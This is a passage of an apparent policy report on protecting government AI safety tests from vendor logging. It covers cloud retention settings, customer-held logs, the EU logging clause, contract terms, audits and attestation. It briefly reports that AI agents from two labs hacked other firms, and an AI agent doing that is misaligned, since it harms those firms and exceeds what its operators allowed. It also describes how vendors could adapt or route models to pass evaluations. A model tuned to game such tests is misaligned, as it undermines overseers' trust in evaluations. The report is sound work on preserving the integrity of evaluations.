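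The team should also check these details:

- A setting applies only in the AWS region where the team made it. If the harness switches from Virginia to an unconfigured region in Oregon, Bedrock uses the model's default there.
- Project settings work on only one of the two endpoints, bedrock-mantle. The other, bedrock-runtime, uses the account's setting, so a strict project does not protect requests sent that way.
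- Turning off storage in a single request does not guarantee zero retention. AWS may still keep a copy for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve.

An evaluator that needs zero retention should set retention to `none` for its whole AWS account in every region it might use. A mistake will then usually produce an error before AWS has stored anything. An evaluator cannot count on this with zero data retention (ZDR) on Anthropic's own API.

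### Does Anthropic receive Fable traffic from Bedrock?

Official pages from 2026 seem to conflict on whether Fable 5 data leaves AWS. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* stated that AWS shared Fable 5 prompts and answers with Anthropic, and that provider_data_share was the only mode available for the model. AWS warned customers in its launch announcement, quoted by the security research firm Securosis, that their data would "leave AWS’s data and security boundary". But Anthropic says in its current guidance that the retained data stays in AWS.

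Between June and October, AWS changed the arrangement by introducing aws_review, which keeps content inside AWS and has AWS's own staff do the human review. The late-November version of the page covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and states that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on Bedrock in June should assume that Anthropic received the questions. Anyone who tested it between July and September should ask AWS when the sharing stopped.

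Accounts that opted in to provider_data_share in June still work, and AWS does not require them to change the setting. An evaluator should still switch to aws_review, because the old setting would already permit sharing if AWS started sharing content again.

AWS's abuse-detection rules let staff review only traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its retention guide allows review of any Fable request. The evaluator should plan for the broader policy. The June version of the guide covered Mythos 5, but the current version doesn't mention it, so an institute with access to Mythos on Bedrock needs a written answer about that model.

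Customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can avoid this retention until 31 December 2026, because they get ZDR for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock. After that, AWS will again store all their traffic for up to 30 days. If a team with this exemption ran its test in December under ZDR and repeated it in January, the January run would leave a complete copy of the test with AWS.

### Microsoft and Google

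Microsoft and Google rely more on contracts and approvals. On Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic itself processes Claude's traffic, customers set Claude's data retention separately for each Azure subscription (a billing and administrative unit). A ministry with zero data retention therefore needs a second subscription to test a Covered Model such as Fable, and it should keep other Claude work out of that subscription.

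Google Cloud customers also have to turn on retention to use Covered Models. Google and Anthropic still give conflicting accounts of who receives the data. AWS resolved a similar conflict by changing its service and rewriting its guide. Until Google explains what it shares, an evaluator should assume that Anthropic may receive the text.

### Why a dedicated instance does not keep the operator out

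On an ordinary API, one machine may process requests from a defence office and a bank at the same time. A dedicated instance reserves computing capacity for one customer, which protects that customer from the others. If two customers shared a prompt cache, for example, one could guess the other's instructions, send them, and learn from an unusually quick response that the guess was right. Separate machines prevent this and make response times steadier.

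On a dedicated instance, which serves only one customer, the operator still installs the software that decrypts requests. It also collects error reports and can log in to repair the machine. The traffic may even be easier to interpret, because every request comes from the same office.

How much a dedicated instance hides from the vendor depends on who administers it. The vendor sees very little if the instance runs in the evaluator's own cloud account, sends its logs to the evaluator's storage and has no network route to the vendor. If the vendor manages the instance, it may see as much as it would on its ordinary API. Companies may call both arrangements dedicated, and some also sell reserved capacity, which guarantees speed but may not reserve a particular machine. The evaluator should ask who can log in, where the logs and classifier results go, and who installs updates.

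A dedicated instance can cost far more than a single test justifies. Suppose one costs $50 an hour and the operator requires a 30-day contract. The office would pay $36,000, or $18 for each of its 2,000 requests. The same test would cost $100 on the ordinary API at five cents a request. The instance makes more sense if several agencies share it or the office tests all month. The office could also ask the operator to keep the model version fixed, which would make repeated tests easier to compare.

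### Government and classified clouds

The large cloud companies sell separate environments for government work. AWS GovCloud and Azure Government are sets of American data centres for sensitive, mostly unclassified work, and both companies run other regions for secret and top-secret work. Google relies more on extra controls within its ordinary cloud, but it also sells Google Distributed Cloud, which can run on a customer's premises with no connection to Google.

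Classified clouds restrict where the machines are, who works on them and which networks can reach them, but they do not necessarily prevent the vendor from reading the prompts. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, for example, whereas OpenAI operates the safety systems around its own classified deployment. An evaluator using a classified cloud should find out which arrangement applies before assuming that the vendor is not involved.

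Retention rules in a government region may also differ from those in the commercial cloud. AWS warns that its services can vary by region and has a separate guide for its European Sovereign Cloud. Before relying on commercial documentation, a team should check whether its government region offers a retention mode such as "none" and how that mode works there.

New models often reach these environments late because the host has to install them and officials have to approve them. The model may also be a different version, such as Claude Gov, so results from the commercial model may not apply.

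### Running the weights yourself

An evaluator that has the weights and its own machines can run the model without an outside operator. If it rents the machines, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the machines' owner could in principle read the text, but the model's developer receives nothing.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The office would need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and more to answer questions. The office also has to manage its own logs. Software that runs models may record prompts by default, and a forgotten log on a shared disk could expose the test to people in the government who should not see it.

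Testing the weights directly differs from testing the commercial product, because the weights do not include the vendor's classifiers, hidden instructions or hosted tools. This suits an institute that wants to know what the model itself can do, but it cannot show whether the vendor's safeguards would stop an attacker. Few evaluators besides the European Commission can demand the weights of a closed model.

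### Keeping the logs with the customer

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that lets customers keep the logs themselves while the vendor's software still searches those logs for misuse.

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. For customers with ZDR, it works like this:

1. The model reads the prompt and answers it as usual.
2. The prompt and answer go into encrypted storage that the customer controls.
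3. OpenAI's automated systems read related requests together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act, for example by restricting the account. The customer can investigate, and may choose to share the text in order to appeal.

Because the customer now stores the content, the test office has a second copy of its questions to protect.

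Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", stores the logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. After giving written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and move that customer to Private Retention. It may then store flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. An evaluator that had planned on ZDR would have to decide whether to continue testing once OpenAI held copies of some of its questions.

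The change could also break the harness. Private Retention covers the main text endpoints but, unlike ZDR, does not cover embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. A team that uses embeddings to compare answers with a marking guide would need to do that step elsewhere.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in early September, lets customers keep their activity data in their own Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a "rolling window" of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send alerts to the customer, whose staff review them.

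| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI: Private Retention | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where content is stored | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | Not specified in the terms | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What automated systems read | Related requests and answers | Flagged content and a sample of requests | A rolling window of traffic |
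| What the vendor's staff learn | Category and severity | A limited safety signal | Not specified |
| Who reviews flags | The customer | Automated systems, or OpenAI's staff if the law requires it | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic |

Anthropic lets customers choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, each as a separate option. An evaluator that turns on the first two but forgets automated review could keep every log in its own account and still permit review by Anthropic's employees, so the contract should list all three protections.

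Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window. A longer window keeps more of an evaluator's test in storage and lets the software compare more test rounds. The customer also has to provide people to handle the alerts. A weapons test could produce hundreds of alerts, and the people who read them need permission to see the test questions.

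Both systems are still being introduced. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to try OpenAI's version. OpenAI planned to begin the wider rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By late November, its terms listed Private Safety Processing as an option for ZDR customers and referred them to Appendix A of the white paper for details of Private Retention. OpenAI also offers ZDR for GPT-6 Astra to eligible customers, subject to approval.

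Anthropic began offering customer-held storage in November. Its application form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying does not guarantee access. AWS still describes customer-held storage and keys on Bedrock as planned features. A team should ask whether the option works on its chosen platform before scheduling a test that depends on it.

### What customer-held keys can and cannot do

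Controlling the encryption keys doesn't give a customer full control over who can read the data, because the vendor's software has to use the keys too. OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, a separate feature that encrypts stored application state, is an example. OpenAI creates a data key, which encrypts the stored text. The customer holds a master key in an outside key-management service and uses it to lock the data key. OpenAI never sees the master key, but it needs permission to ask the service to lock and unlock data keys, so the customer gives it a role in the customer's cloud account.

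While that permission lasts, OpenAI's systems can read the stored text. If the customer withdraws it, those systems can no longer unlock the data keys, and the text becomes unreadable once any unlocked copies have expired. The customer can also have its key service record each unlocking, which would show unusual activity but not what the software did with the text. This arrangement protects well against someone who steals the stored files, but less well against the vendor, who wrote the software that uses the permission.

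*The Batch*, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar objection to both new systems in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, observing that hiding data from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. The monitoring software must decrypt the text to scan it, wherever it is stored. An evaluator therefore has to trust that the software sends back only the promised signal and will still do so after an update. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems of such designs.

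Customer-held storage still helps because the vendor has no archive of test questions that an employee could search or a thief could steal. The vendor would also find it harder to use the questions in building its next model without anyone noticing. The evaluator can delete the questions itself once the monitoring period ends.

### What a flag still reveals

Suppose Private Safety Processing sends OpenAI an alert marked "biological, high severity". OpenAI can't reconstruct the question from this. If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take only 32 values, or five bits of information. Even if all 400 questions in a test set off an alert, the labels would total 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, about as much as two sentences of ordinary text. A developer could not train a model to pass the test from so little information.

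But OpenAI also knows whose account it is and when the alert arrived. How much it learns depends on what it expected. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a defence logistics office is testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Such a test would produce this alert 90% of the time, while an ordinary logistics test would do so by mistake 2% of the time. After one alert, the probability of a biological test becomes

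(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

A single alert has raised the probability from 5% to 70%. If OpenAI already thought a safety institute was 90% likely to be running such a test, the same alert would raise the probability to more than 99%, but OpenAI would learn much less from it.

A series of alerts reveals more than a single alert. The number of alerts suggests how much of the test deals with biology. If the alerts are more severe in the second round than in the first, the evaluator may have found a better way around the safeguards. Alerts that begin the week after a suspicious outbreak could suggest that a government is investigating it.

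The evaluator can tell the vendor beforehand which broad categories it will test and over what period, so that the alerts reveal little the vendor doesn't already know. The two sides should also agree on a contact who can confirm that an alert came from an authorized test. Otherwise the vendor may suspend the account, and the quickest way to restore it may be to hand over the test questions. If the subject of the test is secret, the evaluator shouldn't announce the test and needs an arrangement in which no signal reaches the vendor.

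### Choosing an arrangement

A team can split the test, sending harmless questions to the vendor's API and running the sensitive ones in a stricter environment. It should run perhaps 50 of the harmless questions in both, because hosts may use different software or settings, and a model with the same name may score differently. If the two sets of scores differ by more than chance would explain, the team should report the results from each environment separately.

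| Type of test | Where to run it | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions that the office would be willing to publish | The vendor's API | Whether the questions reveal anything as a group |
| Unpublished questions about routine work | A cloud host that stores nothing, or the vendor's API with ZDR | Whether the host also develops one of the models under test |
| Weapons or cyber questions for an unreleased or less-safeguarded model | The vendor's API, with customer-held logs if available | Which alerts the vendor will receive, and who will explain them |
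| Sensitive but unclassified questions based on real plans | A government cloud, or a dedicated instance with no route to the vendor | Who can log in, and where classifier results go |
| A set of questions that an official has classified | A classified cloud, or weights on an approved machine | Whether the vendor's cleared staff or safety systems can read prompts |
| Questions that no outside company may see | Weights on the evaluator's own machines | Whether a model with available weights can answer what the office needs to know |

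## What law and contracts can require

An evaluator who has to run a test on a vendor's machines may still be able to forbid the vendor from recording the test. The most direct legal rule of this kind is European, and only the European Commission can use it. Other evaluators have to rely on voluntary commitments, procurement rules and negotiation.

### The Commission's power to switch off logging

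Article 2(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission order a vendor to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to a model. The Commission may do this "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

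Under the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the vendor's documents aren't enough to judge whether it complies, or if the office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). It has to consult a board of member states' representatives, and it may begin by discussing the vendor's own tests and safeguards with the vendor. The Commission then requests access, stating its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

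Before the first question arrives, the vendor knows why the Commission is testing its model. If the request concerns biological weapons, disabling the logs will hide the individual questions, but the vendor could still prepare its model for the subject.

The regulation leaves the Commission to decide whether to order the vendor to disable its logs and how much logging to stop. Without an order, the logs keep running as usual. A record of "access" could include the time and volume of requests as well as their text, and a vendor may argue that it needs the times and volumes to protect its servers. A safety classifier that scans a question and alerts an employee without saving anything may not count as logging. The Commission's order should therefore deal separately with content, metadata and classifier results.

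The wording became slightly weaker before adoption. The March 2026 draft, which PPC Land quotes, would have let the Commission order a vendor to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final version mentions only disabling them. The difference is probably small, although a vendor can switch a disabled logger back on more easily than it can reinstall one. Neither version expressly requires the vendor to delete records it has already made. The Commission could probably require deletion itself, because its decision has to specify the conditions of access.

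Article 2 does not specify how to check that the vendor has complied. The Commission can request access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, where it could at least look for signs of a violation.

A vendor may also lack the power to comply fully. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the Commission that vendors often offer their models on cloud platforms they don't own and may have no right to grant access to those platforms. For the same reason, if the Commission tested Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, an order to Anthropic would not stop Amazon's logging. The Commission would need to use Anthropic's own API or reach a separate agreement with Amazon.

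### The dispute over the logging clause

Supporters of the clause worry that a vendor could monitor the Commission's tests and adapt its model's behaviour, as Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute. Disabling logs makes it harder to adapt the model between rounds of testing, but it does less to stop a vendor that recognizes the Commission's account.

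BSA asked the Commission to delete the clause, arguing that Article 92 provides no legal basis for it and that a vendor without logs cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe, another trade association, objected on security grounds in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The AI Act requires vendors of the most capable models to protect them against cyberattack, and CCIA Europe argued that a vendor cannot do this properly with its logs switched off. It added that the vendor might also break rules enforced by data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators.

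These objections are serious when the Commission has access to a model's weights or source code. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the vendor, and a log might be the only evidence of the theft. The objections are much weaker for questions sent through an API, because the evaluator receives only answers. The vendor can record that an authorized account connected at ten o'clock without recording the questions it sent.

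As compromises, BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on, and CCIA Europe proposed controlled evaluation environments that keep the logs but protect the evaluation's confidentiality. The words "to the extent necessary" could allow either. For example, the vendor could encrypt the log and give the Commission the only key, so that the two would have to open it together if they suspected theft.

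The Commission kept the logging clause but made concessions elsewhere. It raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days and allowed vendors to comment on the independence of the experts it appoints.

### Who cannot use the European rule

The power belongs to the Commission and presumably covers independent experts who test on its behalf. National ministries, AISI and CAISI cannot invoke it.

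Defence testers face a further limit. Article 2(3) of the AI Act itself, which is unrelated to the logging clause, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still applies to a commercial model that an army also uses, so the Commission could evaluate that model for risks to the public. But this gives the army no right to have the vendor's logs switched off when it tests the same model for military use.

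The rule may not cover unreleased models either. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which is when AISI and CAISI do some of their most important testing. Companies have a strong interest in reading this exemption broadly. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October after their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. For models already on sale before August 2025, full enforcement begins only in August 2027.

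The Commission doesn't appear to have used the logging power yet. The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent vendors requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In these requests the Commission asks vendors for answers and documents, so it has no test questions to hide at that stage.

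### What signatories of the EU code have promised

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, may help evaluators outside the Commission. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter covers outside evaluators who take part in a company's risk assessment, mostly before the company releases a model. Signatories promise not to undermine these evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' express permission, according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

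Read literally, this promise is broader than ZDR because it requires the evaluator's permission even for analysis by a classifier. A vendor might argue that an automatic misuse check does not undermine a test, and the code is unclear on this point. An evaluator who objects to classifiers should say so before testing.

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 sets a looser rule than the appendix. Signatories may access, store and analyse evaluation results to assess and reduce serious risks from the model, but they still promise not to train on the test inputs or outputs without express permission. For example, a vendor may study a question about nerve agents to improve its safeguards, but may not use it to build a better model to sell.

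Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains both promises. Meta declined to sign the code. Companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

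An evaluator is not a party to the code and probably couldn't sue a vendor for breaking it. The evaluator could complain to the AI Office, which would make it harder for the vendor to cite the code as proof that it obeys the Act. That gives a large vendor some reason to keep its promise, but it does not compensate an evaluator whose questions have leaked.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the company for money, operations or management and is free from its control. A government safety institute should qualify. A defence office that pays for API access to compare products probably isn't taking part in the vendor's risk assessment, so Appendix 3.5 doesn't protect it. But the office can copy the appendix's promise into its own contract, and a company that has signed the code will find it hard to argue that the wording is unworkable.

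### How the code fits with compulsory retention

Anthropic signed the code and later made 30-day retention compulsory for its Covered Models. It could argue that this retention is consistent with the code, since Measure 3.5 lets it store evaluation results from released models to reduce serious risks, which is roughly why it retains the data. It might also treat an evaluator's acceptance of the retention setting as express permission. An evaluator who doesn't want to give permission should refuse it in writing before accepting any standard terms.

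The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of an index that grades companies on safety, quotes Anthropic's statement that external evaluations before release use API access "with zero-data-retention settings to prevent content storage". The index lists AISI among the testers and reports that AISI received an early snapshot of a model. External organizations also gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could reproduce them. Those summaries can reveal part of a test even if the API stores nothing.

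The index dates from November 2025, seven months before the Covered Models rule. An evaluator should ask Anthropic whether the practice still applies and whether it overrides the two-year retention of flagged text. If Anthropic retains flagged text from an evaluation under Appendix 3.5 without the evaluator's permission, that will be hard to reconcile with the code.

The code also gives companies reasons to want test material. Before releasing a model, a signatory has to send the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office may ask for many more. A company that has stored nothing will have to get the samples from the evaluator. The evaluator could offer to send them straight to the AI Office, as the code already allows for some other information about external tests. The company must also keep a detailed description of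 its evaluations for at least ten years after release, so an evaluator should write its findings assuming the vendor will still have them several model generations later.

Under Measure 3.5, signatories also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test released models and follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service and not endangering public safety. Suspending an account because the evaluator published an embarrassing result would presumably count as technical retaliation. The vendor may normally delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

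### American agreements and procurement rules

In May 2026, NIST announced new CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements support testing in classified environments. The announcement contains nothing about whether a developer may log CAISI's questions or how long it may keep them.

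One stated purpose of the agreements is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so developers presumably learn at least some of what CAISI finds. Evaluators from across government may also take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. Another agency that contributes questions should ask CAISI which logging terms apply, because it will not have negotiated them.

Industry much prefers this voluntary approach to the European rule. BSA, which opposed the Commission's logging clause, praised CAISI in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Nextgov/FCW also reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release. The order, issued in June, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration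 was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not tell whether it restricts logging.

If a developer keeps logs for 30 days and an agency begins testing 30 days before release, the developer will still have every question the agency asked on the day before the model comes out. It could use them to adjust the model the agency has just tested. A ban on storing the questions would be better here than a ban on training on them, because a developer can correct a particular answer with a new instruction or filter, without training.

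For ordinary federal purchases, the main rule on vendors' use of data is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires agencies' AI contracts to permanently ban vendors from using non-public agency inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This ban should cover secret test questions that an agency writes and sends to a model. But a vendor could still store the questions, read them or use them to choose between two versions of a model. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so many defence tests need other protections.

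The Pentagon has a stronger standard clause for cloud services, DFARS 252.239-7010. It forbids contractors from accessing, using or disclosing government data unless the contract authorizes it. The clause also covers data that the contractor creates by processing government data. The contractor may use that data only to run the service, unless the contracting officer approves another use. A classifier's score for a test question would probably count as such data. The contractor must also confirm that it has disposed of the data and give the government access to its staff and premises for audits.

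This clause covers much of what an evaluator needs, but it applies only if it is in the contract. An ordinary API account comes with the vendor's standard terms instead. The Pentagon has been rewriting its procurement rules, so a contracting officer should check the clause's current number and wording.

Civilian agencies may eventually get more detailed help. NIST announced in March 2026 that CAISI and the General Services Administration plan to write guidelines for testing AI systems before agencies deploy them. Those guidelines would be a good place for a standard clause on vendor logs, since small agencies are unlikely to write a good one themselves.

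### Britain's reliance on agreement

AISI announced in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential, because someone who knew them could manipulate the results. This policy binds AISI's own staff but doesn't oblige a vendor to discard the questions AISI has sent through its API.

AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to disable its logs, so it depends on what each developer agrees to. It can make a good argument from Appendix 3.5, since most leading Western developers have signed the code. But the AI Act does not apply in Britain, and the EU's AI Office has no duty to protect AISI's questions, so AISI needs a contract if it wants a promise it can enforce.

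### How much an evaluator can demand

An evaluator's bargaining power depends on what the vendor would lose by refusing. A ministry that plans to spend £20 million on a model can make good terms a condition of the purchase. A safety institute usually buys nothing, so it may have to accept weaker terms or drop its most sensitive questions. It can still publish the terms each vendor accepted, which might embarrass the less generous vendors.

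Negotiators should begin with a short clause that states the basic rule. The office with 400 logistics questions might propose this:

> The vendor will not store or analyse the evaluator's content after it returns an answer, and no person may read that content. The vendor may keep metadata only for billing and security. It will not use content, metadata or derived signals to train, select, adjust or route any model, or to study the evaluator's plans.

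The words "select, adjust or route" prohibit conduct that a ban on training alone would allow. "Route" bars the vendor from sending the evaluator's requests to a special version of the model. The clause still allows a classifier to read a prompt before the model answers, which most vendors will insist on. The contract needs a separate sentence on application state if the team plans to upload files or save conversations.

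The rest of the contract has to cover exceptions and enforcement. Some of the objections in the table come from the industry's response to the Commission's draft, and some come from vendors' published reasons for keeping data. The others are objections a negotiator should expect.

| Term | What to ask for | What it prevents | What the vendor may object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data classes | Separate rules for content, application state, metadata and derived signals | The vendor keeps field names or classifier scores because the contract mentions only prompts | It needs some metadata for bills and security |
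| Purpose limits | A list of permitted uses, with everything else forbidden | The vendor uses the questions to choose a model version | It cannot repair faults it may not study |
| Named exceptions | A trigger, a time limit and a list of permitted readers for each exception | An open-ended phrase allows storage for years | It cannot foresee every emergency or legal duty |
| Notice of changes | Written notice before new terms apply, and no changes during a test | The vendor starts storing questions halfway through a test | It may have to react to an attack at once |
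| Deletion evidence | A signed statement that names the systems, backups and dates | Copies survive in a backup or support ticket | It cannot easily remove one customer from a backup |
| Audit rights | Inspection by someone both sides accept | The evaluator has only the vendor's word | An inspector might see trade secrets or other customers' data |
| Consequences of breach | Payment for new questions, a free retest and a right to cancel | Breaking the promise costs the vendor nothing | The payment could exceed the price of the test |

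### The terms that are hardest to agree

A safety test will probably trigger some of the exceptions, so the contract should settle what happens to flagged text. It can require the vendor to call the evaluator's named contact when a classifier flags text. If the contact confirms within 24 hours that the request belongs to the test, the vendor deletes the flagged text. If nobody answers, the vendor may keep it for a fixed period, perhaps seven days, while it investigates.

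A court may order a vendor to preserve data, and no contract can cancel that order. But a contract can require the vendor to tell the evaluator about the order where the law allows, store the data separately, and delete it when the order ends. A vendor that stores nothing has little to hand over, so the basic ban on storage is also the best protection against court orders.

The notice period for a change in terms should be longer than the test. If a run takes two weeks, 30 days' notice lets the team finish under the old terms and decide later whether to test again. In an emergency, the contract could let the vendor suspend the service immediately, but not start storing questions without notice. A suspension would take up the evaluator's time, but lost time is usually easier to replace than a secret test set. The contract also needs a clause giving it priority over the vendor's online terms,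 because otherwise the vendor could override the negotiated terms by updating a web page.

Vendors are likely to resist audits more than any other term. CCIA Europe worried that one outside expert might evaluate several competitors and leak their secrets. An evaluator can address this concern by letting the vendor reject an auditor who works for a competitor, and by limiting the inspection to the systems that handled the test. The evaluator should not accept a clause that requires the vendor's consent to each audit, because the vendor could refuse when it had something to hide.

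Damages alone may not deter a breach. Suppose the office spent $500 on each of its 400 questions, and the vendor would owe the $200,000 cost of replacing them if caught misusing them. If the office had a one-in-ten chance of discovering the misuse, the vendor's expected loss would be only $20,000. A right to cancel a purchase from which the vendor expected $5 million in profit would add $500,000 to that loss. The threat of cancellation is less credible once the office depends on the model, so the office should keep the right to cancel until it has repeated the most important parts of the test with new questions.

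The same terms have to bind everyone who handles the questions. A contractor that runs the test needs to include them in its contract with the vendor, and a cloud host needs its own agreement if it can read or store the traffic. The office should ask for copies of both agreements. A vendor's promise to a contractor may be of little use to the government if only the contractor can enforce it, so the contract should let the government enforce it directly.

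An office that can't get all seven terms should insist first on the data classes, the purpose limits and a closed list of exceptions, because those define what the vendor has promised. Audit rights are of little use if the contract lets the vendor keep the test questions.

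## Checking whether the vendor kept its word

A government evaluator can see that zero data retention (ZDR) is on but cannot confirm from outside that nobody copied the test. The vendor's server returns the same answer, at practically the same speed, whether or not it saves the question to disk. The evaluator therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, all of which requires trusting someone.

### Settings, certificates and logs

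The easiest check is to read the setting back through the API. On Bedrock, AWS lets a customer look up the retention mode of an account or project, and the mode that applies to a particular model. The test harness can do this before and after each run, and stop if the mode is anything but "none". The team can also test whether Bedrock enforces the setting by sending a harmless request to a model that requires retention, which should produce an error when the mode is "none".

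These checks would catch a project that somebody forgot to configure. They prove that the host has recorded the right setting and that the software receiving requests applies it. But the customer still has to trust that every other program behind the API applies it too, including the ones that write error reports. Trying to fetch an old answer proves little, because AWS can hold safety copies that customers cannot retrieve.

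A compliance certificate adds an outsider's opinion. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for example, an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period, usually by examining samples. If a vendor's deletion program fails for 1% of files and the auditor examines 25, the chance that all 25 look right is 0.99^25, or about 78%. The report would still show that a deletion program exists and that someone checks it. But the auditor may not have examined the systems that handled the evaluator's questions. The vendor also pays the auditor and helps decide what the audit covers.

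The scope of a review can matter more than its length. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on Google's Private AI Compute, a service designed to keep prompts hidden even from Google. Its reviewers checked, among other things, whether a crash could expose private data, a risk few customers would think to ask about. But they worked remotely, and the review excluded the confidential computing platform that the service relies on. An evaluator should read a review's scope and limitations before its conclusions.

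Access logs are more specific because they can show who opened a particular customer's data. Besides its tamper-proof log of human reviews, Anthropic offers eligible customers "access transparency" logs. A common way to protect such a log is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Changing an entry changes its hash, so if the evaluator keeps a copy of yesterday's last hash, the vendor cannot rewrite yesterday's entries without the evaluator noticing.

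The log covers only the routes that the vendor connected to it. It may have no entry for an engineer who copies a whole disk, or for a program that reads the text before it is archived. The evaluator can ask the vendor to have a reviewer open one harmless record, then check that an entry appears. If it does, the log works on the official route, but the evaluator still has to trust the vendor that there is no other route.

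### Sending in an auditor

An auditor with a security clearance can look for those other routes. The most useful exercise is to follow a single request. While the auditor is at the vendor's site, the team sends a harmless question containing a unique phrase. The auditor searches for the phrase in every system that handled the request, including classifiers, caches, error reports and backups. An ordinary text search would miss copies that are compressed, encrypted or stored as token numbers, so the auditor also needs tools to decode them.

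The auditor should read the code that decides what to log, because finding no stored requests on a disk doesn't show whether the system would log a request from a different account or one that triggered a classifier. Records of network traffic can reveal machines that the vendor left off its list.

This kind of inspection is much better evidence than a certificate. It can show that particular systems did not keep a particular request on a particular day. But a dishonest vendor could switch off a logger before the visit and restart it afterwards. Unannounced visits make this harder, if the contract allows them. The evaluator still depends on the auditor's skill and on the vendor giving access to everything that matters.

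### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets the evaluator check the software every time, before sending anything. The model has to run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep the machine's operator out. *Double Blind Evals* gives a clear account of the process, which has four steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the program that serves the model.
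2. **Signed report.** The processor lists the hashes in a report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The report includes a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. It also includes a public key that the TEE created when it started.
3. **Comparison.** The evaluator compares the hashes with those of a published build. If anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical program, which engineers call a reproducible build, an independent expert can read the code, compile it and confirm that the hashes match.
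4. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the evaluator's software locks the key to the question file with the TEE's public key and sends it. Only that TEE can unlock it. If anything differs, the software sends nothing.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. On NVIDIA's newer systems, the hardware encrypts the connections between the main processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GPU releases the keys for these connections only after attestation succeeds.

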